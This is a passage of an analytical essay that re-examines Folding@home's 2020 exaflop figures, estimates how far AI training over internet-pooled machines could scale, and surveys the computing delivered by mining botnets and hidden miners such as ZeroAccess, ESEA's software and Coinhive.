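280,000 × 3.53 + 4,800,000 × 0.0127 ≈ 988,000 + 61,000 ≈ 1,049,000 teraflops, or 1.05 exaflops

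Graphics cards supply 94% of the sum, which is 4% above the published 1.01 exaflops. Rounding the number of cards to the nearest ten thousand explains less than half of that gap, and AMD's cards probably explain most of the rest. The totals in the 25 March table fit a credit of 3.53 teraflops for each NVIDIA card but only about 3.0 for each AMD card. If AMD's share of the cards was the same 18% at the paper's peak, counting AMD's cards at the lower rate brings the sum down to 1.02 exaflops.

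The website and the paper therefore used nearly the same speeds per device, so the gap between 1.5 and 1.01 exaflops comes almost entirely from the number of devices.

Switching to native FLOPS makes a larger difference. The paper's native speed for a graphics card is 1.672 teraflops, and the speed of a processor core stays the same:

280,000 × 1.672 + 4,800,000 × 0.0127 ≈ 529,000 teraflops, or 0.53 exaflops

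Zimmerman and colleagues call the pool "the first exascale computer" in their abstract but mention the x86-equivalent unit only in the methods section at the end. The 25 March total is half as large when measured in native FLOPS, and the same ratio would put the 12 April total at about 1.2 native exaflops.

### How conservative the assumptions were

Zimmerman and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they assumed every device was slower than hardware sold before 2015. NVIDIA's GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach 5 native teraflops, three times the speed they assumed. An Intel desktop processor from 2013 can reach 0.046 teraflops per core, more than three times their figure. At those speeds, the pool's total would have been 1.6 native exaflops, or 3.2 x86-equivalent exaflops.

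The margin is smaller than it looks, because 5 teraflops is the GTX 980's theoretical peak. The card has 2,048 arithmetic units, each able to do two operations per cycle at about 1.2 billion cycles per second. If the folding software reached half of that peak and the owner left the PC on two thirds of the time, roughly the availability Anderson found among BOINC's volunteers, the card would deliver 1.67 teraflops, which is the paper's figure for it.

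So the assumption is about right for a GTX 980 and conservative only for faster cards. Many gamers had faster cards by 2020, but the pool also included old and cheap ones, and Folding@home has not published how many there were of each. Half a native exaflop is a reasonable central estimate of what the pool could sustain when it had enough work, but the true figure could easily be half or double that.

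People who build on the headline number inherit these problems. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a newsletter from a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, takes 2.43 exaflops as the pool's throughput. It calculates that 100 days at that rate would supply about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough for an AI training run the size of GPT-4's. With 0.53 exaflops the answer is 4.6 × 10^24. The first total is twice the European Union's 10^25 threshold for extra duties on developers, and the second is less than half of it. (Whether scattered PCs could train such a model at all is a separate question.)

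### The comparison with Summit

IBM's Summit was the world's fastest supercomputer in early 2020, and nearly everyone who wrote about the exaflop compared Folding@home with it. Two journalists, Shilov and Thubron, wrote that Folding@home was 10 times and 15 times as fast as Summit, respectively. They divided a website total by Summit's Linpack score of 148.6 petaflops. Zimmerman and colleagues, who are scientists, got a ratio of only five because they used a smaller total for Folding@home and divided it by Summit's theoretical peak of 200 petaflops.

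Both of Summit's figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the GTX 980's 5 teraflops are for 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so Summit's 32-bit peak would have been about 400 petaflops. The table shows how many times faster than Summit the pool appears on each basis.

| Folding@home figure | Against Summit's Linpack score | Against its 64-bit peak | Against its estimated 32-bit peak |
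|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 exaflops (50 days, x86-equivalent) | 16 | 12 | 6.1 |
| 1.01 exaflops (three days, x86-equivalent) | 6.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.53 exaflops (three days, native) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The bottom right-hand figure is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, but it is still rough. Summit's peak is calculated as if every circuit were busy, while the paper's speed per card already allows for some idleness, which biases the ratio against the volunteers. For a large batch of separate protein simulations, the volunteer pool may well have been faster than Summit, though probably not by a factor of ten.

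The ratio means very little for other work. Linpack is a tightly coupled calculation, so Folding@home's volunteers' computers could not have run it at any useful speed. The same objection applies to Zimmerman and colleagues' claim that the pool outran the top 100 supercomputers combined, and to Thubron's claim that it outran the top 500.

### The peak in H100s

AI researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA chip most widely used in AI in 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 teraflops for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 989 teraflops for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. By those ratings, 2.43 exaflops is equivalent to roughly 36,000 H100s at 32 bits or 2,500 at 16 bits.

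| Folding@home figure | Exaflops | H100s at 32 bits | H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April website total, x86-equivalent | 2.43 | 36,000 | 2,500 |
| April website total, native (estimated) | 1.20 | 18,000 | 1,200 |
| Paper's peak, x86-equivalent | 1.01 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Paper's peak, native | 0.53 | 7,900 | 530 |

The native rows are better to use because NVIDIA's H100 ratings don't count an exponential as twenty operations. The two columns then differ by a factor of about 15, though neither column is exact.

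The 32-bit column is the natural choice for protein simulation, but it excludes the H100's matrix circuits, which supply most of its computing power. By this measure the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 104.8 teraflops, is faster than an H100.

The 16-bit column is closer to what AI developers do with the chip, but it is unfair to the volunteers because it counts the H100 at its low-precision speed and their cards at 32 bits. Some of the cards on sale by 2020 also ran much faster at 16 bits. NVIDIA had been putting matrix circuits into gaming cards since 2018, though the older GTX 980 had none and would have gained little or nothing. If every card in the pool had sped up fourfold, as the RTX 5090 does between its 32-bit and 16-bit ratings, the paper's native peak would equal about 2,000 H100s instead of 530. The real number would have been lower because many of the cards were older.

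The comparison also mixes peak and sustained speeds. The H100's ratings are theoretical peaks, while the speeds credited to volunteers' cards were well below the peaks of good cards. A pool of 280,000 GTX 980s would have had a combined peak of 1.4 native exaflops, equal to that of about 21,000 H100s at 32 bits.

A fair estimate for the pool as the paper counted it is therefore several hundred to about 20,000 H100s, depending on the work and how much performance is credited to each card.

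### Set beside AI data centers

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter estimated the world's stock of AI computing at 15.7 million H100-equivalents and the largest data centers at about 300,000 each. Epoch AI has since revised the data center figure and now estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 470,000 by late December 2025. It also later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running because new chips take time to install.

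Both figures have grown a lot in 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest site on Epoch AI's current list, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.019 million, and New Carlisle has 818,000. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch's published figures suggest that the current world total is probably 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would raise 15.7 million to about 41 million. A separate estimate based on data centers gives a similar total. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, so the 99 sites that Epoch tracks, with 15.7 gigawatts between them, would hold about 17 million. In September, when Epoch tracked 86 sites, its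 *AI data centers* estimated that they covered 44% of the world's AI computing. Applying that share to the current list gives about 39 million. That estimate is probably too high, because the smaller sites probably have older chips and the share covered has probably risen with the number of sites.

Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed at 8 bits, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 teraflops at that precision. The pool's 32-bit conversion doesn't fit that definition, since newer AI chips have gained much more speed at 8 bits than at 32, but it gives the most generous estimate. Even if the April total was worth 36,000 H100s, that is about 1/40 of Colossus 2 and roughly 1/1,000 of the world's AI computing. Converted at 16 bits, the same total is about 1/600 of Colossus 2.

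This gap opened recently. In August 2024, the largest AI data center had 80,000 H100-equivalents, only about twice the highest figure for the pool. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier.

Gaming cards have improved too, so the 2020 exaflop quickly becomes outdated as a measure of what a given number of volunteers could supply. Epoch's totals cover dedicated AI chips, not gaming cards. If each of the 280,000 cards at the paper's peak were replaced with an RTX 5090, their combined peak 16-bit performance would be 117 exaflops, equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. That is over 200 times the paper's native peak on the 16-bit conversion, and 8% of Colossus 2. A real pool would supply far less, since the RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's most powerful gaming card and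 most volunteers would bring something slower.

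## Training AI models on machines pooled over the internet

Folding@home could use hundreds of thousands of scattered graphics cards because its simulations could run independently. Training a language model, however, involves steps that have to run in order. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training improves them by processing batches of text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each batch, the computer calculates a gradient, a list showing how much to change each parameter and in which direction. The next batch starts from the changed parameters.

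The usual way to share this work is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The machines then average their gradients and make the same changes to every copy. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so at every step each machine has to send and receive a set of numbers as large as the model.

### Five thousand years on home connections

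Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 63 million tokens per batch makes about 235,000 updates. Home upload speeds are typically around 60 megabits per second. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits and has to travel once in each direction:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

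235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

This is communication time alone, so faster graphics cards would not shorten it. By the same method, home computers could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes.

Consumer cards also have too little memory to train large models. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine has to store the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. A card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and training a single copy of DeepSeek v3 would fill the memory of nearly 450 such cards.

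Machines that drop out disrupt AI training more than protein folding, because in ordinary data parallelism all the other machines wait for the missing gradient. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues report in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021) that with several hundred active volunteers, most training steps had at least one participant with network trouble. They note that one slow connection can cut the speed of a conventional system by orders of magnitude.

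### Sending less data, less often

The simplest remedy is to synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the overall change. That would reduce Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce the ten years to about 15 months.

Participants can also leave most of the numbers out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

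(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The update was therefore 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit one. Each participant saved what it left out and added most of it to the next update, so a parameter that needed many small changes in the same direction would eventually get them.

Neither method helps when the model is too large to fit on a machine's graphics card. In that case, developers use pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine runs the text through its layers and passes the results to the next machine. Corrections later travel back along the same route. Doubling the width of the layers roughly doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the computing, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time for larger models.

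*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that produces 5,120 numbers per token at each handover between machines. A passage of 4,096 tokens therefore produces 671 megabits, which take 11 seconds to upload at 60 megabits per second. Their company, Pluralis Research, reduced this a hundredfold by designing the layers so that about 50 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. The design restricts what the layers can learn, and without it a model of the same shape would have had about 12 billion parameters.

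### What extra participants cost

When participants train separately between synchronizations, their copies drift apart, and averaging them undoes some of the progress. The more copies there are, the greater the loss. Epoch AI took figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) and found that going from one DiLoCo participant to eight was like losing a third of the computing, so the same result would take 1.5 times as many operations. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for *n* participants is:

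extra computing factor = 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

For 10,000 participants this gives a factor of 6, though that is a long extrapolation from eight. More encouragingly, the same study found that DiLoCo's results improve relative to ordinary training as models get larger.

Slow connections also reduce the share of time machines spend computing. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 100-megabit connections, with participants synchronizing every 100 steps. With eight participants, the machines spent 36% of their time computing. With 16 sharing the same total batch, they spent 21%, so doubling the number of machines increased the useful work by only about 17%. The model was also slightly worse after training on the same amount of text, with perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rising from 18.65 to 19.99.

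Synchronizing less often kept the machines busier but harmed the model more. With eight participants and 500 steps between synchronizations, the share of time spent computing rose to 74%, but perplexity rose to 22.67. That loss is much larger than the "small reduction in performance" that Epoch AI reports for DiLoCo at 500 steps, so the method's bandwidth savings seem to depend heavily on the setup.

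### Who has trained what

The first serious attempts used small models. Diskin and colleagues tested their system on ALBERT-Large, which has about 18 million parameters, so a full exchange of gradients takes about 20 seconds on a 60-megabit connection. Each device worked at its own pace until together they had finished a very large batch. To limit the damage from dropouts, the devices averaged their gradients in small groups, then regrouped and averaged again. With 64 devices in groups of four, three rounds give every device the exact average, and one failure affects only that device's group. Diskin's team then trained a language model with 40 volunteers.

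*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer run that took 22 days on consumer hardware, compared with more than three months on a server with eight V100s, data-center chips from 2017. The pool therefore did the work of at least about 33 V100s.

Later runs are far larger. The table lists four that trained a model from scratch. The totals for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B are estimates based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

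| Run | Participants | Hardware | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 at once | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | At least 8 B200s each | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 60 machines at once, 330 in all | Mostly gaming and workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own machines | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
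| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 machines | One A100 each | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by total computing. Anyone could take part who had at least eight B200s, NVIDIA data-center chips a generation newer than the H100. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that renting that much hardware costs about $50 an hour and writes that "almost no one can join." Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then synchronized for an average of 70 seconds over test connections with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. An earlier internet run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get.

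Strangers could return bad results, a problem BOINC had handled by sending the same work to two hosts and comparing their results. Covenant-72B's organizers instead tested a sample of the updates to see whether they made the model better at predicting text. They gave an update a negative score if it helped more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender, because the sender had probably copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, so they had a motive to cheat and were not volunteers in the SETI@home sense.

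Pluralis-8B came closest to using home machines. It ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, and 55% of the contributed machines had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090). Another 22% had the L40S, a data-center card, and the rest had professional workstation cards. But Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit download connection, which would exclude most gaming PCs. The median machine had 504 gigabytes, which few people have at home, so many contributors were probably using servers, perhaps rented, with gaming cards in them.

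Pluralis also supplied a substantial part of the computing. Its machines ran the first and last of the model's seven stages, which had 30% of the pool's rated computing power, and it kept four machines in each of the other stages. The pool's theoretical peak was 39.7 petaflops at 16 bits, about the same as 40 H100s, and training used 24% of it. Avraham and colleagues calculate that the pool processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the training recovered without intervention even when many left at once. This is good evidence that training can continue as machines join and leave when there are 60 contributors, though Folding@home had thousands of times as many at its peak.

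Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B but was only a test. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, split the model across single A100s, an older data-center chip, in five American data centers. Training stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Covenant-72B's training text. Macrocosmos lists consumer machines as future work.

The part of Bittensor that trained Covenant-72B may attempt a larger run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model it has released under its new name, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, has 10 billion parameters.

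### Could Folding@home have trained GPT-4?

Epoch AI's estimate for Folding@home is 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as much computing as was used to train GPT-4 and roughly 40 times as much as was used for Covenant-72B. Nearly every assumption in the estimate pushes the figure up.

The estimate uses the website's total of 2.43 x86-equivalent exaflops, a unit that gives extra credit for functions that matter little in AI training. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) gives the peak as 1.2 "full-precision" exaflops, probably the same total in native FLOPS. Using the three-day native figure of 0.53 exaflops instead lowers the estimate to 4.6 × 10^24 operations.

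Full utilization is just as doubtful. When Epoch AI estimated what a group of data centers could train, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, it assumed that the chips would achieve 30% of their peak speed. It made no such allowance for Folding@home. Applying 30% to the 0.53 exaflops would count some of the idleness twice, however, because Folding@home's assumed speed per card was already well below a good card's peak. It is cleaner to start with 280,000 cards at the 5-teraflop peak of a GTX 980, assume that owners leave them on two thirds of the time, and apply the 24% utilization that Pluralis achieved:

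280,000 × 5 teraflops × 2/3 × 0.24 ≈ 0.22 exaflops

0.22 exaflops × 100 days ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

The pool would also have had to stay the same size. If hosts left at the rate Anderson reported for BOINC and nobody replaced them, the pool would average 63% of its starting size over 100 days, and the total would fall to 1.2 × 10^24. That is about a seventeenth of Epoch AI's estimate, but two and a half times Covenant-72B's total. The utilization figure may be too low for old cards, which compute more slowly and so would spend less time waiting for data.

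AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which helps the volunteers because some of the cards in the 2020 pool were much faster at 16 bits than at 32. The gain is far larger with current hardware. With 280,000 RTX 5090s and the same allowances for availability, utilization and departures, the pool would supply about 10^26 operations in 100 days, five times Epoch AI's figure. A realistic mixture of cards might average a fifth of that speed, which would bring the total back to 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's figure is therefore much too high for the 2020 pool but reasonable for a pool of the same size today.

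None of these totals includes the loss from dividing training among so many participants. They also assume that the cards could take part. A GTX 980 has 4 gigabytes of memory, enough to train about 250 million parameters, and Pluralis would not have accepted it. Nobody has shown that a model of GPT-4's size can be trained across thousands of small cards on home connections.

### Running a finished model

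Pooled machines are much better suited to running a trained model than to training one. Each question can be answered independently, and the parameters no longer change. If the model fits on one graphics card, each machine can keep a copy and answer questions by itself. The pool then works much like Folding@home, with each question as a work unit. Home connections are easily fast enough because text takes up very little space.

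Larger models have to be split across machines, which makes them slow to answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers before the next can start. BigScience's *Petals*, a project for running models on volunteers' graphics cards, reports up to 6 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to 4 for the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, both models from 2023. That is enough for a chat, but at 6 tokens per second an AI agent would need about 28 minutes to write 10,000 tokens for a task. These speeds are for one stream of text. A pool's total output could be much higher, because a machine that has passed on one person's token can start on another's.

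Newer tools try to avoid splitting a model between machines. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a tool that pools the computers a team already has. It runs a model on the user's own machine if possible, sends the request to another machine if not, and divides the model between several machines only when it has to.

Some training consists largely of running a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Separate machines can generate the attempts, because each attempt is independent and can come from a version of the model a few updates old. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, used this method to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts did four times as much computing as those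 updating the model. Epoch AI does not say what hardware the machines used. For INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster.

### How large the pools could get

Epoch AI thinks slow connections are unlikely to stop decentralized training from reaching the scale of the best commercial models. It mainly doubts whether anyone can gather enough machines. By its count, the largest decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest commercial runs grew about fivefold a year. The decentralized runs were still about a thousand times smaller. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect it to this decade.

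The most recent runs suggest that growth has slowed. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out about 15 months earlier. That is a little over fivefold growth a year, no faster than the commercial runs, though two projects are weak evidence of a trend.

The gap in computing speed may also be wider than Epoch AI reported. In December 2025, Epoch AI put Covenant-72B's network at 0.9 exaflops, about 1/300 the speed of a leading data center. The run started on 12 September, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*, a post by the project's team. It had finished by early February. Spread over those five months, its 4.8 × 10^23 operations average less than 0.04 exaflops.

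Long, who founded Pluralis, argues for much larger pools. He says owners of scattered machines can use cheap electricity that no data center could reach and avoid much of the cost of cooling. Low utilization also matters less if a card would otherwise sit idle. His most ambitious claim is that decentralized training could assemble several orders of magnitude more computing power than any one company and so produce the best models.

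Long does not expect volunteers to supply the computing power. He concedes that volunteer computing peaked at about a hundredth of what Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone. He proposes paying people instead, as cryptocurrency networks do. Epoch AI estimates that networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times the size of current ones, and the upper figure is based on Bitcoin, which also pays its participants.

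Sixteen A100s in different places rent for about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B participant's eight B200s, so Cruz presents Orion-100B as the economic case for small machines. The lower price makes it easier to join but does not make the training cheaper, because the eight B200s have about 3.6 times the peak 16-bit speed by NVIDIA's ratings. Per petaflop, the A100s cost roughly $4 an hour and the B200s $2.80.

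Pluralis-8B gives some idea of how many people want to take part. Over 40 days, the run received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses, and 404 of them were never admitted because the run was usually full. Demand was higher than Pluralis could use, but tiny beside the 400,000 devices that joined Folding@home in two weeks. The hardware requirements kept out most of the public, and training an 8-billion-parameter language model is a less compelling reason to volunteer than fighting a pandemic.

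## Computing taken without permission: mining botnets and hidden miners

A botnet is a network of infected devices controlled by someone other than their owners. Unlike Folding@home's volunteers and Covenant-72B's paid participants, those owners did not choose to join. Most botnets send spam, fake clicks on advertisements or flood websites with traffic, none of which takes much computing. The main exception is cryptocurrency mining, which is almost entirely computing, so mining botnets are the best evidence of how much computing power a network of hijacked machines delivers.

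Mining also leaves records. Miners compete for new coins by making repeated guesses and calculating a hash of each one, a short code derived by a fixed formula. The first to find a hash that meets the target receives the coins. One PC might need more than a century to win, so most miners join a mining pool, which combines their work and divides the coins in proportion to each miner's contribution. Bitcoin's ledger of payments is public, and some pools publish each account's earnings and hash rate (the number of hashes it calculates per second). Researchers who find the account that a piece of malware mines for can often look up how much computing the malware did.

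### Bitcoin botnets, 2011 to 2013

For *BOTCOIN* (2014), Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues collected about 2,000 malicious mining programs from security databases and other sources and identified ten botnets behind them. They traced payments through the Bitcoin ledger, with help from mining-pool operators who had noticed suspicious accounts. The payments they could trace came to about 4,500 bitcoins, worth $118,000 when the botnets earned them. The operations they charted never earned more than 0.4% of the bitcoins created in a day.

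The table gives the researchers' figures for three botnets. They estimated infections by scaling up one antivirus company's detections in mid-2013. The mining rate and earnings for DLoad.asia are a pool operator's rough estimates and cover only one of the two people behind the botnet.

| Botnet | Active | Infected machines | Billion hashes per second | Bitcoins earned | Value when earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
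| ZeroAccess | Dec. 2011 – Nov. 2013 | 17,500 | 3 on average, nearly 20 at peak | 486 | $8,291 |
| BMControl | May 2012 – May 2013 | 204,000 | 10 on average, 60 at the last reading | 3,097 | $46,301 |
| DLoad.asia | Dec. 2011 – June 2013 | 125,000 | Over 100 at peak | 10,000 | $10,000 |

To turn a hash rate into a number of machines, divide it by the rate of a typical processor. The researchers assumed that an ordinary PC processor of the time calculated 4 million hashes per second. For ZeroAccess's average rate:

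3 billion hashes per second ÷ 4 million per processor = 750 processors

By the same method, ZeroAccess at its peak was equivalent to 5,000 processors working nonstop, BMControl at its last reading to 15,000, and DLoad.asia at its peak to 25,000. Each botnet had infected far more machines than that. BMControl's shortfall was mostly due to machines being offline, as only about 16,000 were online each day, or 8% of the estimated infections. Those that were online averaged 3.75 million hashes per second, nearly a full processor each.

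Hash rates do not translate directly into FLOPS. Bitcoin's formula adds whole numbers and rearranges bits, so a hash contains no floating-point operations. The specialized chips that took over Bitcoin mining calculate billions of hashes per second but cannot do floating-point arithmetic. Other cryptocurrencies use different formulas, so their hash rates are not comparable with Bitcoin's.

A mining botnet's hash rate can be converted to flops only by reference to a known processor. If ZeroAccess's 750 processors were all four-core desktop chips from 2013, each core would have had a peak of 0.046 teraflops, according to Zimmerman and colleagues. The botnet's theoretical peak would then have been about 0.14 petaflops, when volunteers were delivering around 12 petaflops.

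These figures cover only part of ZeroAccess. The 17,500 machines are those infected with the programs the researchers had collected, while published estimates of the whole botnet ranged from 1.2 million to 9 million machines. The researchers found only one account that received its bitcoins, and there were probably others. The botnet's mining slowed around midnight Greenwich time, which suggested machines in Asia, but the antivirus data showed the most infections in the United States.

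Estimates based on the whole botnet were far higher. Wyke (2013), of the security company Sophos, multiplied 500,000 machines by 4 million hashes per second each and got 2,000 billion, a hundred times the peak that Huang's team measured. Symantec, another security company, measured only 1.5 million hashes per second from a machine when it tested the malware in its laboratory, but it estimated that the botnet had 1.9 million machines, which would make 2,850 billion. Both totals assume that every machine mined all the time, but ZeroAccess could give each machine only one job, and many were faking advertising clicks instead.

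Faking clicks paid much better than mining. At $100 per bitcoin, Wyke's 2,000 billion hashes per second would have earned about $6,400 a day. He estimated that the botnet earned $90,000 to $200,000 a day from click fraud. Click fraud needs many internet addresses, so that the clicks seem to come from different people, but very little processing power.

Mining on ordinary PCs was also becoming less profitable. In Huang and colleagues' graph of mining revenue, one processor's daily earnings fall from 20 cents to 0.2 cents. ZeroAccess's developers switched off mining almost six months before Symantec took down much of the botnet in autumn 2013, according to CoinDesk's *Why ZeroAccess botnet stopped bitcoin mining* (2013). The account that Huang's team tracked was still receiving small amounts that November, presumably from machines that had missed the update that turned mining off. BMControl's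 operators moved to Litecoin, a cryptocurrency with a different mining formula.

ZeroAccess's mining would have lost money for anyone who paid for the electricity. The researchers calculated that 750 processors, at 30 watts each and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, used $19,710 of electricity in a year, more than twice what the account earned. The owners of the infected PCs paid that bill, so the operators could keep mining despite the inefficiency.

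### ESEA's players and their graphics cards

Huang's botnets were mostly ordinary PCs. In 2013, a hidden miner reached gaming PCs, the kind of machine that later supplied most of Folding@home's exaflop. E-Sports Entertainment, or ESEA, charged players $6.95 a month to use servers that kept out cheaters. To play, they had to install software that gave the company full access to their computers.

From 12 to 30 April 2013, that software also mined bitcoins on customers' graphics cards, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013). The mining code ran only when customers were away from their computers, as volunteer software often does. The state counted about 14,000 affected machines.

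The miner lasted less than three weeks. According to CoinDesk, a customer discovered it and posted about it on ESEA's forum. On 1 May, ESEA replied that it had tested mining on the accounts of two consenting administrators. It first told customers that the miner had earned $280, then corrected this to $3,602.21 over two weeks (GameSpot, *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*), which is 26 cents per computer.

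These earnings imply surprisingly little computing. By Wyke's figures, a billion hashes per second earned about $3.22 a day at $100 per bitcoin. ESEA's $257 a day would therefore have taken:

$257 ÷ $3.22 ≈ 80 billion hashes per second

80 billion ÷ 14,000 computers ≈ 5.7 million hashes per second each

That is only 1.4 times the rate Huang's team assumed for an ordinary processor, although a good graphics card could mine many times faster than a processor. The true average was probably even lower, because Wyke did his calculation later in the year, when each bitcoin took more computing. Many of the 14,000 computers must have been switched off or in use most of the time, or must have had graphics cards that were poor at mining. Like a volunteer pool, a covert pool that runs only while owners are away can't use its hardware much of the time.

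ESEA said an employee had used test code for his own gain, and fired him. The state alleged that a co-founder had supervised the work and let it be done on company time. The company denied the allegations but agreed to a $1 million settlement. The Register's *Gaming co ESEA hit by $1m fine for hidden Bitcoin mining enslaver* (2013) reports that ESEA had to pay $325,000 up front, about 90 times what the miner had earned, and that the state would drop the rest after ten years of good behavior.

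The ESEA case alone cannot show how long hidden use of graphics cards usually lasts. ESEA's customers were competitive gamers, who watch their computers' performance more closely than most people do, and they had a forum where they could discuss what they noticed. They also knew which company to blame, and the state could fine it.

### Coinhive and mining in the browser

By 2017, mining Bitcoin on home computers was pointless, but another cryptocurrency, Monero, had made home mining worthwhile again. Monero's mining algorithm needed a lot of memory as well as processing, which took away most of the advantage of specialized chips. Its developers also changed the algorithm from time to time so that any chip designed for it would soon be useless.

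Coinhive, which opened in September 2017, let website owners mine Monero on their visitors' processors. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (Eskandari et al., 2018) describes how the site owner added Coinhive's code to a page and Coinhive took a share of the proceeds. Visitors did not have to install anything, and mining stopped when they left the page. Some sites asked permission first, but many did not, and hackers added the code to other people's sites. Using someone's device to mine without permission became known as cryptojacking.

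Coinhive operated openly, but researchers had to search the web to find out how many sites used it. In *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, Rüth and colleagues (2018) estimated that Coinhive supplied 1.18% of Monero's mining power. A later comparison of such studies lists their result as 2,287 mining sites among 10 million and about 1,271 monero (XMR) a month, worth around $150,000 at the price of $120 they gave.

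The number of computers is unknown. Other researchers based their estimates on websites' traffic, but they had to guess how long visitors stayed and what devices they used. One team estimated revenue of $189,000 a month from 1,735 sites, and another estimated a total of $1.7 million from somewhat more sites. Rüth and colleagues' estimate is more useful because it starts from Coinhive's share of the network's computing rather than a count of visitors.

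Coinhive closed in March 2019, after about a year and a half. Its pool of visitors' browsers could do very little besides mining. A visitor might stay for a minute, and a protein simulation that needs hours would be lost when the page closed. Short visits are enough for hashing because each guess takes a fraction of a second, needs almost no input data and does not depend on the guess before it.

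### Monero-mining malware

Malware that stays on a computer after the browser closes has mined far more Monero. For *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019), Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil gathered 4.5 million malware samples dating from 2007 to 2019, about 1.2 million of which were miners or programs that supported them. They extracted the accounts that the samples mined for, asked the main mining pools how much each account had received, and grouped samples that shared accounts or servers into campaigns.

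Researchers found 2,235 malware campaigns that had earned 740,927 XMR since 2014, or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. This was worth about $58 million at the exchange rates on the days of payment, where known. The total is probably too low. One popular mining pool, where nearly 5,000 of the malware's accounts were registered, did not publish its payments, and the researchers counted a program as malware only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it or it used an account already linked to malware.

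The malware campaigns earned an average of 13,700 XMR a month over four and a half years, more than ten times Rüth and colleagues' estimate for Coinhive. The two percentages are harder to compare, because Coinhive's 1.18% is a share of mining power in 2018 and the malware's 4.37% is a share of all coins ever mined. Monero paid out more coins per day in its early years, when few people were mining, so a botnet that started in 2014 could collect many coins with little computing. One such campaign earned 21,389 XMR, worth only $42,000 when it received them.

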